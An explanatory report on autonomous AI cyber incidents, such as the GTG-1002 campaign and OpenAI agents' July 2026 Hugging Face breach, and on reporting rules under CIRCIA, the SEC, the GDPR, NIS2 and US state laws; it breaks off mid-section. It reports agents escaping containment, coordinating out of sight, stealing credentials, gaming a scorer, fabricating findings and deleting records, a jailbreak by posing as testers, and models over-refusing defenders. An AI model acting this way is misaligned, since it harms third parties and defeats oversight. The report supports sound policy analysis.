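# Autonomous AI cyber incidents: who must report them, which authorities act, and what CISA guidance and AI safety institutes contribute

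## What an autonomous AI cyber incident is, and the cases of 2025 and 2026

An autonomous AI cyber incident is one in which an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps to access or interfere with computer systems without authorisation. An AI agent here means a language model that is connected to tools such as a command line or a browser and works through a long task on its own. During an intrusion, it picks the next machine to probe and the next password to try, and changes course when an attempt fails. Hackers have automated parts of their work for decades, but with conventional scripts that repeat the steps their authors wrote.

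Some of these incidents are attacker-directed, meaning that a human attacker gave the agent a hostile goal, while others are uninstructed, meaning that no human directed the intrusion. US guidance of October 2026 calls a category closely related to uninstructed incidents a "control incident". "Uninstructed" refers only to the intrusion itself. Most of the known cases from 2026 began in security tests, where a developer tells a model to break into a practice target, but nobody told the model to break into the real company it reached.

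The difference matters for reporting because rules on cyber attacks were developed for cases in which an intruder hides and a victim notices. An uninstructed incident also involves the company that trained the model. That company may have a nearly complete log of the attack but not know for weeks that it happened.

### An attacker-directed case: GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They got around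 the model's training against such work by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive testing.

Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check what it claimed to have stolen.

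This operation meets the definition above because Claude chose and carried out the steps between human checkpoints. It is a borderline case, though, and one can fairly object that an operation with such checkpoints is not autonomous. Anthropic contrasts it with intrusions it had identified in June 2025, in which humans directed the work throughout. Those intrusions would probably not meet the definition.

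Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude*), about two months after detecting it. The public facts come only from Anthropic, which named no victims. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, also lists about 30 targets in its entry for the campaign, but describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

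### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran it without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped containment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, which let them reach the open internet.

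The problems began two months earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team saw instances of this. That same day, other agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that episode to the July breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop.

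On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the package service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, Artifactory, and on 7 July it resumed its cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that the company missed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

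Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, through a different flaw. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. On 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's production systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). The activity ended on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 July onwards. The 9 July start presumably reflects the agents' preparations on other companies' services.

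The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also harvested credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found that they had accessed only five customer datasets and operational metadata about search queries. The datasets' names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another cyber benchmark. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. On 13 July an agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the source code, but the change never reached production.

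Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the breach public on 16 July. By then the company had fixed the vulnerability, reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists, but it did not know whose model had attacked it or whether the agents had reached customer data. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

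OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure set off an internal investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. That day, nine days after the first entry into production, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) made the attribution public on 21 July in a post it has since updated several times. In the 28 July update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

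On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, released one of 91 pages (Fortune, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows a larger incident than the July posts had suggested. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

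METR also disagrees with the first accounts of the attack's purpose. Like Hugging Face, OpenAI said in July that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. The agents' reasoning and messages were mostly about the automatic scorer, which they expected to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

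Two sets of records, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, document the break-in and agree on the essentials. The evidence for the message board and the number of agents is METR's reading of material that OpenAI supplied. Three METR researchers spent six days on the premises and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR's review did not cover the events of May or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped to validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore the source for the missed warnings, the claim that it never intended to release the research model, and the date on which it connected its agents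 with the breach. That date may be the most important fact in the sequence for a reporting rule.

### Who can owe a report, and what a reporting rule contains

In the July breach, OpenAI, which trained the model, was the developer. Hugging Face was the breached organisation, and JFrog was the vendor of the exploited software, with its own customers to protect. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities.

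Duties can also fall on an outside evaluator, a firm that builds or runs tests for a developer. OpenAI ran the July test itself, on its own infrastructure, but an outside evaluator figures in several of the cases below. The last party is the deployer, the business or person who puts a model to use. OpenAI was also the deployer in July. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the deployers were the spies, who are not expected to file a report.

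Any reporting rule has to specify who must report, which facts trigger the duty, what the deadline is, who receives the report, what it must contain, and what the penalty is for failing to report.

What an authority can learn about an incident depends on who reports it. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the damage but not its origin. OpenAI had the logs needed to explain the origin but had not yet connected them with any damage.

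Reporting rules differ in how much must go wrong before they apply. A rule triggered by serious harm to an outside organisation would not have covered anything at OpenAI before 11 July. If the trigger were a model escaping its developer's control, the rule might have applied on 5 July, or even in late May.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. For example, if a 72-hour limit started on 5 July, when responders found that agents controlled the package service, it would end on 8 July, three days before the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems. If it started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it would end on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

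The report may go to a cyber security agency, a sector regulator, an AI regulator, the police or the people whose data the intruder took, and one incident can require separate reports to several of them. Early reports contain little detail. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not say whether the agents had reached customer data; its technical timeline, which the security software company Elastic dates to 27 July, narrowed the answer to five datasets. Organisations that must give a complete account at once will guess, which is a reason to ask for a short first notice and a fuller report later. A binding duty differs from guidance partly because it carries a penalty, whereas an organisation that ignores a cyber agency's voluntary advice breaks no law.

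### The other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside evaluator whose test environment the models were using.

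In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

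The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. A reporting duty that begins when the victim becomes aware of an incident would have begun for them on 27 July, when Anthropic contacted them, and might never have begun without the company's review.

In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It has since agreed with METR on an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. The assessment that reports this search also revises the July account, in which Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models and had accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning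 and recklessness. It also discloses that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post did not mention.

| Case | Act | Discovery | First notice to victim or authority | Public disclosure | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 (one organisation not yet reached) | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
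| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026, exact day not known | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | Not known | 5 August 2026 | Meta's statement; unnamed sources in the press |
| Google (Gemini), three companies | May 2026 | Not known | Not known | Late September or early October 2026 | Google's confirmation of the incidents |
| Medicare portal | See the section on Australia's planned law | – | – | – | – |
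| German wiki | See the section on the EU AI Act | – | – | – | – |

The date of the fourth Anthropic disclosure comes from Infosecurity Magazine. The Meta date is that of Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), although Fortune (2026) places the news a day later. Fortune also reports that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information, a technology news site, broke the story. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as brief and vague. Most of the detail comes from Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, whose unnamed sources said that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed the victim's internal systems during work with Irregular.

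Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, according to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes. The same report links Irregular to similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. If only developers had to report incidents, these related failures involving one evaluator would be reported separately by four companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

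## What a breached organisation must report, and to whom

A company breached by an AI agent must file nearly the same reports as one breached by a criminal gang. In the US, a cyber security agency, the securities regulator and the fifty states each have their own rules, and a company with European customers must also meet EU and UK rules. These rules differ in what triggers a report, how long the company has to file it, and when that period starts.

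### Why a missing human attacker rarely matters

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has the clearest definition of a breach. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure. A law-firm commentary on the Hugging Face breach, published by Mondaq, points out that this definition depends on the security failure and its consequences. The definition expressly includes accidents, so it has never required a human perpetrator. UK law uses the same definition.

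American definitions work similarly. Under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure, a cyber incident is an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses the phrase "unauthorized occurrence", and explained when it adopted its rule in 2023 that an accident can qualify even if nobody has confirmed malicious activity.

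Criminal law, by contrast, depends on someone's state of mind. As Mondaq notes, the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to secure access and know it is unauthorised. It is unclear how that applies to a company whose AI agent chose the target itself. A breached organisation does not have to settle that question before it reports.

Some rules have wording that could be read to exclude incidents caused by autonomous AI. California requires notice to residents whose data an "unauthorized person" has acquired, and New York uses similar words. A company could argue that software is not a person, but the argument looks weak. California defines a breach as an unauthorised acquisition of data, and the copied data will normally end up on a machine that some person or company controls. EU rules for cloud providers refer to "suspectedly malicious" actions. This should also cause little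 trouble, because a victim who sees an intruder stealing passwords will suspect malice, whatever the developer says later. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, discussed below, has the most awkward wording of the three.

### CIRCIA: a statute that still lacks its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) gives a covered entity 72 hours to report a covered cyber incident to CISA, the US cyber security agency. Under the U.S. Code, the 72 hours start when the entity "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. That is later than the first odd log entry but may be well before an investigation ends. A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours.

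CIRCIA's reporting requirements do not bind anyone yet. The U.S. Code leaves it to CISA's final rule to determine which organisations and incidents the law covers, and CISA has not published that rule. Federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, and some pipeline, rail and aviation operators also send it the reports they owe under transport security directives. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* omits these operators and describes federal civilian agencies as the only organisations that have to report.

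CISA's final rule on incident reporting is late. CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April of that year, and Congress had set a deadline of October 2025 for the final version. According to Hunton (2026), a law firm's account of the rulemaking, CISA missed that deadline and then set a target of May 2026. It planned public meetings for March and April but postponed them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed. The meetings took place in June, with more than 1,200 participants. CISA also missed a September target, and on 1 October 2026 it sent the final rule to the White House for review. MeriTalk (2026) found the rule still pending on 11 November, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December.

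The text under review is not public either. Wiley Rein, another law firm, says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal. National Law Review (2026) refers to the requirements of the "Final Rule" and expects it to take effect in early 2027, but any description of the rule's contents, including the one in the next few paragraphs, has to rely on the 2024 proposal.

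The proposed rule would require reports from organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, finance, healthcare, communications and information technology, if they exceed the federal small-business size limit for their industry. It would also cover some smaller organisations, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities (cited in Mondaq, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the largest category is 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors, which already report to the Department of Defense.

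**What they would have to report.** An incident must be "substantial", which the proposal defines through four kinds of effect:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems
- a disruption of the organisation's business or its delivery of goods and services
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host of data, or the supply chain

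The proposal covers the first three kinds of incident "regardless of cause". Under the fourth, if an AI agent breaks into a cloud company, a customer might have to file its own report about access that would otherwise be too minor to report.

The statute and the proposal both exclude incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. This exclusion covers attacks by testers a company hires to test its own systems. It would not apply to any of the 2026 cases where an agent left its test environment, because the owners of the real systems had not requested any testing.

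A covered entity would also have to file supplemental reports promptly whenever it learned something substantially new, until it had fully resolved the incident. The discovery that the intruder was another company's AI agent would probably count as substantially new. The statute requires identifying information about the responsible actor only "where applicable", so an organisation could report on time without knowing who or what had attacked it.

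The proposal would also require entities to keep records of a reported incident, including logs, for two years. Some may find this difficult. Zack Finstad of the security firm Logically told Infosecurity Magazine that some systems retain only 30 days of information, which does not help an organisation that learns of an incident after 60 days. The intrusions by Anthropic's models into other organisations show why longer retention matters, as they began in April 2026 and Anthropic first contacted victims on 27 July.

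CIRCIA has no fixed fine for failing to report. Under the U.S. Code, CISA first asks the organisation directly for the information. If it doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and if the organisation ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General for a civil action. CISA must consider how hard it was to tell whether a covered incident had occurred. State, local, tribal and territorial governments are exempt from this procedure.

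Organisations that report get some protection in return. The U.S. Code exempts their reports from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws, and there are limits on using a report against the organisation that filed it. These protections do not cover the incident itself. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Infosecurity Magazine that they do not cover answers given under subpoena either.

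Companies have complained most about overlap with other rules. Under the proposal, a report to another federal agency could count as a report to CISA, but only if the two agencies had an agreement to share substantially similar information. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text is not out yet, so it is hard to judge how well CISA has done this.

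### CISA's voluntary form, and whether it covers AI

Reporting to CISA is still voluntary for most private companies. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a new online reporting form. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), it includes questions on malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. The form also uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods, so that CISA's analysts can compare reports from different victims. An organisation can file without signing in, and the official notice estimates 30 minutes for the whole task. CISA's earlier *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, prepared for the approval of a replacement form, allowed three hours for a first report, most of it for gathering information.

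The new form probably has no question about AI. None of the press accounts mentions one, and CISA's draft *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set* does not contain one. The draft's incident categories closely match those in the accounts of the November form, but the draft omits several drop-down lists, and CISA may have changed it before November.

A victim could still mention an agent in the incident summary, under "Other" in the list of incident types, or in the optional section on attribution, which has a space for the "threat actor's" name. But CISA cannot easily count what organisations put in free text. If one victim writes "AI agent", another writes "automated framework" and a third leaves the space blank, a search of the reports will miss some cases.

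There are two reasonable arguments for leaving the question out. The first is based on CISA's alert of 30 November on attackers' use of agents, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA said that these tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers but let them work at greater speed and scale. On that view, the ATT&CK terms already record what a defender needs. The second is that victims often cannot answer the question. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent system from its behaviour but could not identify the model, and a company with poorer logs might not have recognised the agent system at all. Making the question optional and including "unknown" among the answers would meet most of these objections, and the responses would help CISA check its claim about speed and scale.

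The draft also makes little provision for a developer that discovers its agent has broken into another company. It is written for someone who works for the "impacted entity" or has that entity's express authorisation to report, so OpenAI could not have filed the form on Hugging Face's behalf without permission. The only hint of such a situation is "Actor disclosure", the first option in a list of ways a victim may have detected the intrusion.

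CISA will not use this form for CIRCIA. The *Supporting Statement* describes a separate form for mandatory reports once the rule takes effect, so CISA will have another chance to add the question.

### Investors and consumers

Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K already requires a company with shares on a US exchange to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days run from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the intrusion, but it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The public filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but need not contain technical detail that would hinder the response. The company can delay disclosure, at first for up to 30 days,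 if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

An intrusion by an agent can be technically remarkable without being material. If the agent took nothing of value and the company restored its systems in a day, investors may have little reason to care. A small theft of passwords, however, might be material if it exposed the company's largest customers.

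The SEC's definition also includes systems that a company uses but does not own. When an agent breaks into a cloud provider, each of the provider's listed customers may have to assess whether the loss is material to its own business. The definition also covers incidents that are "conducted through" a company's systems and put those systems at risk. If a listed developer's agents took over its servers, the developer would therefore also have to assess materiality, even if no outsider was harmed.

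All fifty states have a breach-notification law to protect individuals, and which one applies generally depends on where the affected people live, not where the company is. These laws have a narrower trigger than the GDPR because most cover only certain kinds of personal information, typically a name together with an item such as a social security number, driving licence number or bank account details. Many also cover a username or email address with its password. The duty to notify usually does not cover encrypted data unless the intruder also took the key.

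Deadlines vary by state. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, though they may take longer if the police request a delay or they need time to establish the extent of the breach. If more than 500 residents are affected, the company must also send a copy of the notice to the state's Attorney General. New York also allows 30 days to notify individuals, and Texas allows 60. A company that loses a national customer database may therefore have to comply with several dozen statutes.

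California exempts data that an "employee or agent" of the business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes. "Agent" here means a representative of the company that holds the data, so the exemption does not cover another company's AI agent.

### EU and UK rules

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data (the "controller") must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European data protection authorities treat a controller as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has affected personal data, so it has a short time to check first. A controller that doesn't have all the details after 72 hours must still notify, and can supply the rest in stages. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected,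 without undue delay, if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to them. It may be exempt from telling them if the data was encrypted or if later measures make the high risk unlikely to materialise.

Cloud companies are often "processors" because they hold data for their customers. A processor must inform its customers without undue delay, and each customer then has its own 72 hours to decide what to report. One intrusion can therefore produce hundreds of notifications.

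The NIS2 directive covers cyber security in important sectors, including cloud computing, and applies whether or not personal data is involved. According to Mondaq, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, an incident notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month of that notification. The reports go to the national cyber incident team or the responsible authority. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers, a more detailed EU regulation also counts as significant a suspected malicious action that compromises the confidentiality of data connected with the service. The final report must cover the type of threat or the root cause, which makes it the most natural place in any of these regimes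 to record that the intruder was an AI agent.

The Cyber Resilience Act places a separate reporting duty on the manufacturer of the software or device that the intruder exploited. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national incident team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, through a common platform. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

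This is the rule where the absence of a human attacker could matter. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. An intrusion directed by an attacker clearly qualifies. If no one instructed the agent to break in, a manufacturer might argue that neither the agent nor its developer was malicious. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support, because it excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. But the exclusion is for testing that promotes the security of the system owner and its users, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers isn't doing that. A cautious manufacturer would report, partly because it will rarely know within 24 hours whether anyone directed the attack.

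European penalties are much heavier than anything in CIRCIA. An organisation that fails to notify under the GDPR can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, again run by ENISA, through which organisations could file reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws at once. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches. It was separate from the changes to the AI Act that the EU agreed in 2026. Under the Commission's text, ENISA would have at least 18 months after the law enters into force before organisations have to use the entry point, so even quick adoption would not have put it into service by December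 2026. Until it is in service, organisations file separately under each law.

In the UK, the data protection rules and the 72-hour deadline are much the same, and the report goes to the Information Commissioner. Larger cloud providers must also notify the Commissioner within 72 hours of an incident with a substantial impact on their service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend this regime to managed IT service providers and data centres, and require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The bill had not become law when the commentary on Mondaq appeared, after OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026. The government planned to bring most of the new duties into force through later regulations, not as soon as the bill passed.

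### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company is listed in New York and runs its European business from Brussels. It stores files for business customers and keeps its own customer records, which include scans of passports and driving licences. On the night of Friday 4 December 2026, an AI agent gets in through an unknown flaw in a commercial file-import tool. It copies 60 passwords and keys used by the company's services, and the records of 20,000 people, including 9,000 in the EU and 700 in California.

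At 09:00 on Monday a monitoring tool raises an alert. By 15:00 the security team is satisfied that an intruder had administrator access and took the passwords and keys. At 11:00 on Tuesday the team finds that the intruder also took the customer records, and warns the maker of the import tool. The maker confirms the exploited flaw at 10:00 on Wednesday. The following Monday, 14 December, management decides that the incident is material.

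| Duty | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Mon 7 Dec, 15:00 | Tue 8 Dec, 15:00 | Belgian cyber security authority |
| NIS2 notification | Mon 7 Dec, 15:00 | Thu 10 Dec, 15:00 | Belgian cyber security authority |
| CIRCIA report | Mon 7 Dec, 15:00 | None yet; Thu 10 Dec, 15:00 under the 2024 proposal | CISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act early warning (owed by the tool's maker) | Wed 9 Dec, 10:00 | Thu 10 Dec, 10:00 | National incident team and ENISA |
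| GDPR Article 33 | Tue 8 Dec, 11:00 | Fri 11 Dec, 11:00 | Belgian data protection authority |
| GDPR Article 34 | Finding of high risk | Without undue delay | Affected people in the EU |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Mon 14 Dec | Fri 18 Dec | Investors, through a public filing |
| California notice | Tue 8 Dec | Thu 7 Jan 2027 | Affected residents, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| NIS2 final report | Notification filed on 10 Dec | Sun 10 Jan 2027 | Belgian cyber security authority |

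Regulators could dispute some of these starting times. The data protection authority might hold that the company was aware of the breach on Monday afternoon, if the team already knew that the intruder had reached the server with the customer records. The SEC might ask why the company took a week to decide that the theft of passport scans was material. Companies therefore usually record who knew what, and when, as the incident unfolds.

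The example leaves out the business customers' files. If the agent opened any of them, the company must tell those customers, who then have to consider whether they must report too. An agent acting without instructions has no obvious reason to demand a ransom, but if an attacker had directed it and demanded one, the company would also have had to report any payment within 24 hours under CIRCIA. According to Mondaq, under the proposal this duty applies even if the attack itself does not qualify as a covered incident.

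Suppose that an AI developer calls on 16 December to say that the intruder was its own agent, which had left a test environment. By then the company has filed every report due in the first week, without knowing that AI was involved. Those reports remain valid, and the company can add the new information in its later GDPR updates and in the NIS2 final report in January. If the monitoring tool had missed the agent, most of these deadlines would have run only from the call, and the company would have had three days to work out what an intruder did almost two weeks earlier.

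### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

Hugging Face reported the July breach to law enforcement. Whether it also had to report to regulators depends partly on facts that are not public.

CIRCIA did not require Hugging Face to report the incident, since the rule was not in force. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have had to report only if it counted as a covered entity. It would probably fall within the information technology sector, and its coverage would then depend on its revenue or its work for the federal government. The incident looks substantial, since administrator-level access and stolen credentials amount to a serious loss of confidentiality even though the agents reached only five customer datasets. The 72-hour reporting period would have started when the company reasonably believed this had happened, at the latest by its public disclosure on 16 July. It would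 have had to file a supplemental report after OpenAI's call on 20 July.

Hugging Face had no listed shares at the time, so the SEC's rule did not apply to it. A listed customer that stored something valuable in one of the five datasets would have had to decide for itself whether the rule required it to report the breach. The datasets appear to be linked to cyber benchmarks, so it seems unlikely that any investor would have thought them important.

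Whether state law requires notice depends on the kind of information the agents obtained. Keys to internal systems and search records without names are not personal information for this purpose. State law probably required no notice unless the five datasets or the private code repositories held items such as identity numbers, or the harvested credentials included users' passwords.

Whether the GDPR required a report is harder to decide. Hugging Face has an office in Paris and many European users, so the regulation very likely applies to it. If the company could link the search-query metadata that the agents reached to users' accounts, that metadata was personal data and the access was a breach. Hugging Face would then have had 72 hours to report it, unless it could show that the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A list of searches for AI models may not carry much risk, though this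 depends on what people searched for and whether their names were attached. The company had not finished its assessment by 16 July, but an unfinished assessment does not pause the 72 hours once a company is reasonably certain that personal data is involved. For personal data inside customers' datasets, Hugging Face was probably a processor and had to notify those customers.

NIS2 would apply if Hugging Face's hosting counts as a cloud computing service and the company is at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 employees or a turnover above €10 million. Both seem likely. Under the detailed EU test, Hugging Face would then have had to report the incident if a suspectedly malicious action had compromised data connected with the service. In mid-July it was dealing with an unidentified intruder that had stolen credentials and was spreading through its servers, and any security team would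 have suspected malice. OpenAI's later explanation would not have removed a duty that had already arisen. Hugging Face would have reported to the authorities of the member state where it has its main EU establishment, presumably France, under that country's law implementing the directive.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties did not apply to this incident because they began on 11 September, two months after OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory. Today, JFrog would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of having reliable evidence of exploitation, provided the exploitation counts as the work of a "malicious actor", which is in doubt. Had the duties applied in July, that warning could have reached the authorities on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. However, it would have described only the software flaw, not the group of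 AI agents that had escaped from a test.

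## What US state laws require of frontier AI developers

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents involving their own models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require reports of "critical safety incidents", which they define in almost identical words. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. It is doubtful that the definition covers the Hugging Face breach, and California has reportedly taken the view that it does not.

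California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*. Illinois's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

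### Who has to report

The duty falls on a "frontier developer", which SB 53 defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The law applies even if the developer has not released the model, which matters because most of the activity in July came from an unreleased OpenAI research model.

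A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a fine for failing to.

These laws do not require an outside evaluator such as Irregular to report unless it trains frontier models itself. A breached organisation does not have to report either, though it can do so as a member of the public. The California office that receives reports must review those from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

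### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

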